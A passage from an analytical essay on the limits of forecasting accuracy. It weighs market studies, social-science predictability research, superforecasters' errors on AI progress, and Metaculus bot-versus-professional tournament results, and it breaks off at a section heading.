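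Either way, the people who benefited were a mixed crowd, many of whom made forecasts with plenty of noise to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor would face a stronger challenge if a model's forecasts improved the averaged forecasts of trained superforecasters who already had simple automated tools. Little noise would be left to remove, so the model would have to be adding something the humans had missed.

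## Attempts to estimate the limit itself

Nobody can observe the true probability of an event such as a coup, so researchers have tried to estimate the limit of forecasting accuracy indirectly. One approach compares a very simple forecasting method with a very good one. If the better method draws on much more skill and information but is barely more accurate, its accuracy may already be close to the limit.

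### Betting markets and simple rules

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) made this comparison for American football, baseball and films, which all have busy prediction markets and plenty of past results. Its football model uses how often home teams win (58%) and the share of its last 16 games that each team won. The model starts from 58% and adds half the difference between the home team's share and the visitor's. A home team that won 75% of its recent games therefore gets a 70.5% chance against a visitor that won 50%. The model ignores injuries, tactics and almost everything else that a gambler might want to know.

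For films, they predicted opening-weekend takings from the number of screens and the number of web searches in the week before. They compared these predictions with those of the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade shares in films for play money. They also included a cruder baseline, which assumed that the two teams in a football or baseball game were equally good apart from home advantage, or that every film would take the average, $8.1 million.

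| Typical error (root mean squared error) | Crude baseline | Simple model | Market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Football, final margin in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, probability of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films, natural logarithm of takings | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The football figures come from more than 7,000 games, the baseball figures from nearly 20,000 and the film figures from 97 releases. The market's error was 3% lower than the simple model's for football and 6% lower for films, and for baseball the two errors were the same after rounding. The average guess of football fans in an online contest came within 1% of the market. Goel and colleagues concluded that extra information brings steeply diminishing returns, and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

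Football and films differ in a way that these percentages don't show. In squared error, the football model removed 11% of the baseline's error and the market removed 16%. The market therefore reflected a good deal of information that the model lacked, although most of the error remained. For films, the model removed 87% and the market 88%, so traders added very little to what could be predicted from screens and searches. Even so, the market's typical film forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.9. A film forecast to take $10 million might easily take $5 million or $19 million.

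These comparisons don't show how much of the remaining error was due to chance. Goel and colleagues tried to beat the football market by combining its predictions with the identities of the teams, but did no better. This makes it unlikely that gamblers consistently overrated or underrated particular teams, though someone with better information about the players might still have won money.

Politics may work differently, but Goel and colleagues note that statistically corrected polls and a model based on voters' views on a single issue had both beaten a well-known election market at picking winners. In a blog post with the same title, Goel (2010) acknowledged that markets might have a larger advantage in other fields.

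### Reeves's case for a low ceiling

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, drew on it in July 2026 when he compared most forecasting questions to next month's weather. In AGI Friday, he predicted that AI forecasters would become only slightly better than the best humans.

Reeves doesn't think this would support Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view of AI as a normal technology, because he treats forecasting as an exception, while they treat chess as one. He compares using forecasting as the test case to concluding that superintelligence is no big deal because it can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

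That comparison is a little too strong, because superforecasters' lasting lead shows that forecasting involves skill. But his general point holds even if forecasting is only partly a matter of luck. A low ceiling on one task is weak evidence about the ceiling on another, so a large AI lead in forecasting would also be weaker evidence about other fields than Narayanan and Kapoor's critics might hope.

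His claim about the ceiling is less firm than it looks. In a footnote to his remark about superintelligence and simple rules, he concedes that "maybe all bets are off for an actual superintelligence" and explains that he means AI over the next couple of years. So he is mostly predicting how good the next few generations of AI will be, and they could reach only a slightly superhuman level even if the ceiling were much higher.

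### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered on Astral Codex Ten that sport is a bad guide because its organisers want it to be unpredictable. Nobody would watch "heightball", his imaginary sport in which the tallest player always wins. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, and they put equal numbers of players on a symmetrical field. Governments have no comparable reason to keep wars and elections close.

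He supports this with two figures on the 0 to 1 Brier scale. In the sports data, the markets scored 0.04 better than someone who said 50% every time, and on Metaculus, professional forecasters scored 0.13 better. The 0.04 figure is right for football, where the market's error of 0.46 on the probability of a home win gives a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. In baseball the difference was only 0.01.

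Some of the 0.13 may have been easy to get, because most of the dramatic events that forecasting questions ask about don't happen. If 30% of questions resolve "yes", someone who says 30% every time will score 0.21, which is 0.04 better than coin tossing, without knowing anything about any particular question. If 20% resolve "yes", saying 20% every time beats coin tossing by 0.09. Alexander doesn't give the share of questions that resolved "yes", so we can't tell how much of the professionals' lead came from judging questions individually.

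Goel and colleagues had anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams. They repeated the football comparison using only games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, 37% of the total. The crude baseline got worse, as expected, but the simple model's error was 13.5 points, against 13.0 and 13.2 for the two markets. Alexander found this unconvincing because geopolitics still looks much easier to predict than football. That is a good reason not to apply the football numbers to geopolitics, but it doesn't address the film results, where a two-variable model did almost as well as the market even though studios don't try to make their takings unpredictable. Alexander replies that the model's inputs already reflect whether a film is a small independent release or a Disney blockbuster, and how many people are interested in it.

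The two sides measure different things. Reeves found that a sophisticated method gained little over a simple one, while Alexander's 0.13 is the gap in Brier score between a coin toss and the best human forecasters. That gap refutes the view that geopolitics is as unpredictable as football. But the professionals still have a Brier score of about 0.12, and Alexander's comparison doesn't show how much of that is due to chance and how much to missed opportunities.

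### Three guesses at a number

Alexander then tried to estimate how much better than people an ideal forecaster could be, using a scale loosely based on Metaculus scores. Tossing a coin scores −20, an average person 0, a crowd 25 and professional forecasters 35. He puts the best human team, Samotsvety, between 40 and 50, and a perfect forecaster, who always assigns 100% probability to the right answer, at 100.

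For each of his three "anchors", he took an earlier advance and assumed that the best possible AI would improve on people by the same amount. To show what each score would mean, he imagined a prediction market at 50% whose traders are somewhere between the professionals and Samotsvety in skill. The last column gives the AI's average forecast for the events that go on to happen.

| The best possible AI improves on people as much as | Score | AI's forecast when the market says 50% |
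| --- | --- | --- |
| prediction markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety improved on professional forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs improved on top players | 85 | 62% |

Moving from 50% to 54% sounds trivial, but the average conceals much larger disagreements. Suppose that the AI can divide the market's toss-ups into two equal piles, with a 64% chance for events in one and a 36% chance for events in the other. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first pile and 36% from the second, so the AI's average forecast for them is

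0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54

An AI that averages 54% could therefore differ from the market by 14 percentage points on every question. One that averages 56% could differ by about 17 points, and one that averages 62% by about 24. The market's Brier score on these questions is 0.25, and the three AIs would score 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19. A government or a company would care about a difference of that size.

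The scores of 56, 65 and 85 are harder to defend. Alexander doesn't show how he got 56 from the markets study, and the answer depends heavily on what "the same amount" means. On his figures, the 55 points between coin tossing and the professionals are worth 0.13 in Brier score, and the 65 points between the professionals and perfection are worth 0.12, so we can treat points as roughly proportional to squared error. There are then at least two ways to transfer the market's advantage:

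- The markets removed 6% of the simple model's squared error in football and 11% in films. Removing the same share of the professionals' remaining error would bring them to a score of about 39 or 42.
- The football market added about half as much accuracy as the simple model had added to the baseline. An AI that added half of the professionals' lead over coin tossing would score about 61. For films the market added less than 2% of the model's gain, so the AI would score 36.

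So the same study can support a ceiling just above the professionals or one well above them.

The second anchor relies on Samotsvety's own account of its record, which Alexander calls "something of an advertisement". That account suggests a score of 50, which is 15 points above the professionals, and Alexander adds another 15 points to reach a ceiling of 65. A reviewer told him that 40 might be more realistic under messier conditions, which would reduce the team's lead to five points and the ceiling to 45. Any error in Samotsvety's score changes the ceiling by twice as much, because Alexander adds the team's lead to its score.

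Alexander uses handicaps to measure progress in chess. When a computer first beat the human champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have erased its advantage. The best programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three because he sees no clear plateau yet. He estimates that three pawns are worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and he equates that gap with the one between Samotsvety and the professionals. If the forecasting gap is 15 points, adding three times that amount would bring the professionals to 80 or Samotsvety to 95, and his estimate of 85 lies between the two. If the gap is five points, the same calculation gives 50 or 55.

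Some of Alexander's draft readers objected that chess suits AI unusually well, since a program can learn by playing millions of games against itself. He replied that he was asking how far top humans fall short of the best possible play, not how easily a machine could learn it. This answers the objection, but the shortfall still depends on the game. Practised players already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a comparison with that game would put the limit of forecasting at the human level. Chess also differs from forecasting in that players see the whole board and lose because they can't calculate far enough ahead, while forecasters may lack facts that no amount of calculation would supply.

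A handicap is still a good way to measure a lead, and in forecasting the natural handicap is time. If an AI's forecasts 60 days before an event were as accurate as a human team's forecasts 30 days before it, the AI could give the team a 30-day handicap. That would measure the AI's lead without Alexander's scale, but it wouldn't show the limit of forecasting accuracy.

Alexander's last conversion, from scores to percentages, also looks wrong. A perfect forecaster would say 100% about every event that was going to happen, so an average of 62% is about a quarter of the way from the market's 50% to perfection. But if the market's score is 42, a score of 85 is about three quarters of the way from there to 100. Alexander warns that the scale is logarithmic, although he says most of the distortion is below zero. Toss-up questions may also be harder to improve on than others. Without some such explanation,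 scores of 56, 65 and 85 would correspond to averages of about 62%, 70% and 87%, so either the scores are too high or the practical gains are much larger than he says.

Alexander guessed some of the reference points with "napkin-math", partly supplied by AI, and says the true gain could be "some totally different amount". He puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond top humans instead of stopping at or slightly above their level. The reference points can't justify those odds, because each is only an estimate of how large a further advance would be if one happened. But they show that he and Reeves may disagree less than the odds suggest, since Reeves could reasonably describe an AI that moved a market from 50% to 54% as slightly superhuman.

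### Limits measured in social science

Researchers with very large datasets can test many methods on the same outcomes and see where accuracy stops improving. Duncan Watts, who co-wrote the markets study, worked on two of the best-known attempts to do this.

The first attempt was the Twitter study by Martin and colleagues, which used 852 million tweets from February 2015. The content of a tweet explained less than 5% of the variation in how often people shared it. Basic facts about the person posting it, such as the number of followers, explained nearly 20%. Adding the average number of times people had shared that person's earlier tweets raised the figure to 42%, or 48% for tweets with complete data. That average alone did almost as well as all the information combined, so Martin and colleagues suspected that most of the remaining variation was random, though they acknowledged that someone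 might find a better predictor.

Their simulation could repeat events that happen only once in real life. It released each post 1,000 times from the same starting point in an artificial network of 7 million users. Any differences between the runs had to be due to chance, so they could measure the limit on prediction directly. When all posts were equally contagious, a perfect forecaster could have explained 93% of the variation in how far they spread. When contagiousness varied by just 15% from post to post, the figure fell to 60%, probably because the most contagious posts also spread the most erratically.

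The simulation gives the only true limit on prediction in any of these studies, but that limit applies to an imaginary world. Each simulated user passes on a post at random, with a fixed probability. A real user may share an article because it mentions her home town, and somebody who knew this could have predicted it. The simulation shows how quickly small events add up if they are random.

In the second attempt, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg, Narayanan and colleagues invited researchers to predict six outcomes, such as school grades, for children in a long-running American study of families. The 160 teams had rich data and used modern machine learning, but their best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model's. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the method,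 so different methods tended to fail on the same children.

We would expect this if the methods had all reached the ceiling, but also if they all lacked the same information. To find out more, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). Many of the families were chosen because the best algorithm had badly misjudged the child's grades at 15. That algorithm had used information collected up to age nine and explained 19% of the variation in grades.

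The teams could not have known some of the causes. One girl's father died unexpectedly after the last survey that the teams could use, and her mother became depressed. A boy at an online school had moved to the basement for the term in question, where he often played video games instead of working. His average grade was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a predicted 3.15.

But other causes already existed when the researchers collected their data. Another girl did better than predicted. When she was small, an elderly neighbour got her ready each morning, so she got to school regularly, but the survey hadn't recorded her wider network of support. A third girl's mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The girl had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, which put her in the same category as children with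 much milder problems. A social worker who knew either family could have made a better prediction than any of the 160 teams.

Lundberg and colleagues count all these cases as irreducible error, because nothing in the dataset distinguished the children from others who had given the same answers. That is correct for a fixed dataset, but a human or AI forecaster can look for more information. It might be hard to know what to look for. The interviews didn't uncover any small set of extra questions that would have improved the predictions much overall, since each child's outcome depended on something different.

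The teams were also short of examples. They had 12,942 pieces of information about each child, but their programs could learn from the grades of only 2,121 children. Every team used the same sample, so the shortage might have limited all their methods, even if the data contained useful patterns. Yan and Rahal say that in newer studies, researchers are beginning to predict social outcomes with high accuracy by using administrative records and even children's autobiographical essays.

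### Calculating a minimum error

A statistical method can sometimes estimate the limit without finding the best forecaster. *As good as it gets?* (Anderson and Bjarnadottir, 2024) starts from the fact that a model must give the same prediction for two cases with identical data. For example, two students have the same sex, race, subject and grades, but one later earns $90,000 and the other $50,000. Any single salary predicted for both will be wrong by at least $20,000 on average. The paper extends this to similar cases, whose predictions may differ only slightly, and uses the known outcomes to calculate the best predictions allowed under that restriction. The error of those predictions is an estimate of the minimum error for any model using the same data.

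The estimates were typically within 10% of the right answer in tests, though the method comes with no guarantee of accuracy. Related methods measure how regular a sequence of past events is. Anderson and Bjarnadottir cite a study of mobile phone records that found that only 7% of people's movements were unpredictable, and another in which predictions reached 87% accuracy against a calculated maximum of 88%. So predictions can come close to the calculated limit when the same people make similar journeys every day.

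Geopolitical forecasting has nothing comparable, because nobody has records of thousands of nearly identical coups. Even with such records, the result would be the minimum error for someone who knew only what was in them.

### A plateau that people mistook for a limit

Political forecasting has already appeared to plateau once. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 experts over almost 20 years. Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that a typical question gave three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between, and experts rated how likely each was.

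The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. More elaborate statistical models, which extrapolate from the recent history of several related variables, beat all the experts. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they did so "vastly". The experts therefore had considerable room to improve, and could have made some of that improvement with public data and a computer.

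In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner argued that knowledge soon stops improving political forecasts, at roughly the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. Doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes added almost nothing beyond that. Gardner and Tetlock wrote that "nobody really knows" how much room there was for systematic improvement. They did not conclude that newspaper readers were near the limit, though that would have been a natural inference if highly qualified people with different specialities all did about as well as a careful newspaper reader.

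The same essay announced the IARPA tournament, which soon produced the superforecasters. They were mostly careful newspaper readers too, so Gardner and Tetlock may well have been right that credentials add little. But superforecasters also updated their forecasts often, argued in teams and made less noisy judgments. More specialist knowledge no longer improved accuracy, but other things still could. We don't know whether superforecasters would also have beaten the statistical models of 2005, because the two never answered the same questions.

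AI forecasters that share sources and training could also reach this kind of plateau. If new information failed to improve their forecasts, that would be better evidence of a ceiling. Yan and Rahal recommend such experiments, in which researchers vary the information behind a prediction and measure how quickly each kind of error falls.

Any such plateau might also apply only to certain subjects. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues re-examined some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. On subjects where specialists had no advantage, accuracy declined faster as forecasts looked further ahead. The samples were small and the forecasters had little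 time to think, but the results suggest that specialists in nuclear weapons had useful information that well-read generalists lacked. For borders, either there was little to know so far in advance or the specialists had been studying the wrong things.

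## Questions on which the best forecasters did badly

Superforecasters have made some large mistakes, above all about how fast AI would improve. A mistake doesn't always show that a better forecast was possible, since a 10% chance of rain may have been the best forecast available even if it then rained. To show that a forecaster could have done better, we need a person or a simple rule that repeatedly forecast more accurately with the same information at the same time. A single success isn't enough, because after any surprise somebody turns out to have predicted it.

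*Exploring Metaculus’s AI Track Record* gives the site's forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI a Brier score of 0.207 on the 0 to 1 scale, not far from the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%. The score alone doesn't show whether the forecasters were bad at these questions or whether nobody could have done much better.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-documented failure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) explains that participants refined their forecasts over four stages, partly in teams, and that the organisers rewarded both accuracy and good written reasons. On questions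 about the distant future, the organisers judged accuracy by how well participants predicted other forecasters' answers.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve, presumably meaning a result at least that good:

| AI achievement | Superforecasters | AI experts |
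| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had heard the experts' case. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups discussed their views for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. Both groups stopped forecasting on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Hadshar lists the arguments that the teams wrote down, including that recent AI progress had been faster than predicted and that the optimists gave the recent past too much weight.

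The experts are therefore close to the kind of rival we need. They may have known more about AI, but much of that knowledge was public, and they had good reason to share it.

### What four questions can prove

The average of 9.7% should be compared with 50%, not 100%. On a question about a test score, the outcome sets the threshold for the event "at least as good as what happened". A perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities for that event would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so they would average 50% over many questions. The experts gave 25% on MMLU, and a calibrated forecaster would give that or less a quarter of the time.

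If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 sets of four, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But a single advance in AI can raise all the scores at once. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that results on five newer benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. If the four questions were perfectly correlated, they would amount to one question, and the chance of doing this badly by luck would be about one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts.

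The real figures must be somewhere in between. The superforecasters were probably too sceptical about AI, but these four questions can't establish that, and moderately bad luck could explain the experts' results. The experts' lead is weak evidence too, because one surprise in the direction they leaned would put them ahead on all four questions. There may also have been very few AI experts, since only five to nine answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive.

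### Knowledge or enthusiasm

People who work on a technology may expect too much of it, and be right whenever it happens to advance quickly. The tournament's climate questions give some support to this suspicion. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups expected too much of green technology, and that the experts were further off:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
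| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Trusting whoever expected more from technology would have worked for AI and failed for hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Since the experts did better on the AI questions, they can't have had much of a lead on the rest. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations behind the median participant.

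In the tournament, the typical individual in either group failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This is the clearest evidence there that individuals had room to improve, since both rules used only information that participants had. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. Combining forecasts therefore removed a good part of the room for improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably count a trend line among the "simple automated tools" they allow human forecasters to use.

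The rule of predicting no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. It would have been very inaccurate on AI benchmarks. A forecaster who expects little change will beat most people on most questions but do badly in a fast-moving field.

Superforecasters do seem to expect the world to change slowly. A 2023 follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could summarise the other side's arguments well. But they remained "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly", and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while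 the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Nobody can score those estimates yet, but the study makes it unlikely that superforecasters disagreed with experts simply because they hadn't understood them.

Enthusiasm about AI doesn't seem to make forecasts accurate either. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior and inclined to expect fast progress, predicted AI results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%) and too high for a programming test (88% against 80.9%). People who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could be due to chance.

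Forecasters who predicted faster progress overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A good forecast of AI progress was therefore possible a year ahead, but not simply by choosing a high number. No group of superforecasters answered the same survey, so we can't say how much worse they would have done.

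### A second round of underestimates

The error is more likely to be systematic if superforecasters repeated it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that began in 2025, long after ChatGPT had given them all reason to revise their views. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared some of the panel's forecasts and some from other people with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

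Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was on the panel, forecast that AI would score 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average in all three groups, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment.

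Todd has argued for years that AI could advance quickly, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, so his ranking of the groups isn't neutral. The questions are also correlated again, because a year of fast progress raises both benchmark scores and revenue. Still, it is harder to attribute the errors to a single surprise when new questions, three years after the tournament, produced errors in the same direction and ranked the groups in the same order.

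His account of his mistakes includes two kinds of error. In early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent acceleration would last, and often put his forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. That may have been the best anyone could do. But he also didn't appreciate that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 2% to 4%. Someone who expects 12% instead of 20% is misreading public data, and could have corrected the mistake the same day.

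The experts' advantage was small compared with the error they shared with everyone else. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. But thousands of people comment on AI, so one person's correct prediction is poor evidence that the rest overlooked something they could have known.

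Systematic error can also show in how forecasters change their minds. Good forecasters do so often, but nobody should be able to predict in which direction. If a forecaster says 20% today and an observer can tell that the figure will probably be higher next year, the forecaster should raise it now. In the panel's first survey, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the likeliest description of AI's impact by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that in the eighth survey their most common choice was "technology of the century", which 43% of them picked. That put them roughly where the experts had started, since 38% of experts chose it in the first survey, rising to 53% in the eighth. A single shift like this is a proper response to new evidence, but several in a row towards the experts' previous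 position would mean that the superforecasters could have improved their forecasts by giving the experts' views more weight earlier.

Systematic errors in particular subjects may be fairly common. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes research on about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some very important areas the forecasts were consistently too high or too low. Anyone who knew the direction of such a bias beforehand could have corrected for it.

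Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction about geopolitical events, so none of this refutes it. The GJP picked superforecasters using geopolitical questions that mostly closed within months, and Hadshar warned in 2023 that there was little evidence that their skill extended to technical subjects, distant dates or events unlike those of the past. How much their record on AI matters for geopolitics depends on why they did badly. If they lacked specialist knowledge of AI, the failure has no bearing on their forecasts of elections. If they assume too readily that the world changes slowly, they should also be too slow to foresee revolutions and sudden wars, and there would be room for improvement in geopolitical forecasting.

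### Forecasts further ahead

All forecasters become less accurate as they look further ahead, and in the GJP even superforecasters did much worse in a question's first week than in its last. Some of this decline is unavoidable because unforeseeable events intervene, but people may also fail to allow for how quickly their knowledge goes out of date.

An invented example shows the difference between the two. A country is either calm, with a 2% chance of a coup each year, or troubled, with a 38% chance. Each year it has a 20% chance of switching conditions, so over the long run it is calm half the time and has a coup in 20% of years. The best possible forecaster knows the present condition and how often it changes. Another also knows the present condition but assumes it will last. A third always forecasts 20%.

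| Expected Brier score (0 to 1) | Best possible | Assumes conditions last | Always says 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coup this year | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.160 |
| Coup next year | 0.148 | 0.154 | 0.160 |
| Coup in two years | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| Coup in five years | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.160 |

The first column rises because events further ahead are harder to predict, whatever the forecaster's skill. It levels off at 0.160, the score a forecaster with no useful information can get by predicting the long-run average. Any score above that reflects the forecaster's own errors. At long range, headroom therefore shrinks for forecasters who know when to fall back on the average and grows for those who don't.

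By this standard, some of the decline in accuracy in the 2022 tournament was due to the forecasters, because as individuals, looking two or three years ahead, they did worse than rules that required no judgment. In the study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, specialists did better than generalists on nuclear proliferation, so the world's unpredictability doesn't explain all of the generalists' errors either. Neither group did better on borders. Comparing both with a rule that no border ever moves would help, but it could only reveal avoidable errors, not prove that there were none.

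Some errors in long-range forecasts can be found without waiting for the outcome. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year. Their median was 3.8% for this happening by 2070 and 3% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least one forecaster must have given inconsistent answers. Replacing both medians with 3.4% would improve the combined Brier score whatever the economy does. The improvement would be tiny, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy, so the error is better evidence of carelessness than of the limits of skill.

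*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that tournaments suit most long-range questions badly because feedback on accuracy arrives so slowly. Big Think reports that it will take 10 to 20 years even to begin to learn whether good short-term forecasters are also good long-term forecasters. So far, the Forecasting Research Institute has found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100, so we can't use the short-term results to decide whose long-term estimates to trust.

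Some of the disagreements about AI will be settled sooner. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and AI experts gave 9%. The superforecasters also forecast when a more precisely defined "advanced AI" would arrive, one that can pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners and three other tests. Their median date was 2060, and their 90% range began in 2035. Metaculus users, forecasting at the same time, expected comparable systems between 2028 and 2040. If such a system arrives before 2035, the superforecasters will have done worse than another crowd of generalists with access to the same news, and specialist knowledge or professional enthusiasm could not easily explain the difference.

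## Contests with AI forecasters as a test of the limit

If the best human forecasters are close to the limit of what can be predicted, AI forecasters should catch up with them and then stop improving, but if the limit is much higher, AI should overtake them. *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), Jutarnji list's Croatian version of an article from The Economist, describes the key question as whether there are limits to prediction that neither people nor AI can cross. In 2026 the best AI forecasters drew level with the human forecasters in two of the main tests. Both views predict a tie at some point, so it matters how precisely the tests measured the gap and which humans took part.

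### Ten bots against ten professionals

Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, programs that research questions and forecast automatically, and has ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus reports, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It chose a team of ten bots by their results on the other questions, to avoid rewarding luck on the shared ones. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

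The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season. The intervals for the first four seasons come from an earlier Metaculus report, and the one for summer 2026 follows from Wilson's p-value. The last column converts each average score into the probability that bots would give to an outcome that professionals put at 70%.

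| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 64% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 70% |

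The gap between the bots and the human forecasters showed no sign of narrowing in the first year, and then most of it disappeared between two measurements. The summer result was very nearly a tie, with a p-value of 0.935, but the interval is wide enough to include a lead of about six points for either side.

The last two rows could be the start of the plateau that Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts. The bots gained about 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and at that pace they would have been roughly seven points ahead by summer, but they were only level. Given the uncertainty in the three scores, though, chance would produce a discrepancy that large about one time in ten, and there is no reason to expect progress to be linear. It will take several more seasons to tell whether the bots have reached a plateau or their progress has only paused.

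The professionals still had some advantages. In spring they beat the bots on 64% of questions, but the bots' wins tended to be bigger. The bots led by 3.5 points on numeric questions and trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions, which are closer to the election questions that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

Individually, nine of the ten professionals also did better than any bot in spring, and four did in summer, when they took the top four places. Luck affects individual rankings more than team scores, but here it probably favoured the bots, because the best of 274 bots has had many more chances to be lucky than the best of ten people. The bots gained a lot from combining their forecasts mathematically. In spring the top bot alone was 4.5 points behind the professional team. Adding many weak bots made the combined forecasts worse, and a team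 of all 274 finished 12 points behind in summer.

The professional team's forecast was also only the median of its members' separate forecasts. Teamwork made the GJP's volunteers more accurate, so ten professionals who worked together might still be ahead of AI. Metaculus hasn't tested that kind of team, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought would be the hardest for AI to beat.

### The Metaculus Cup

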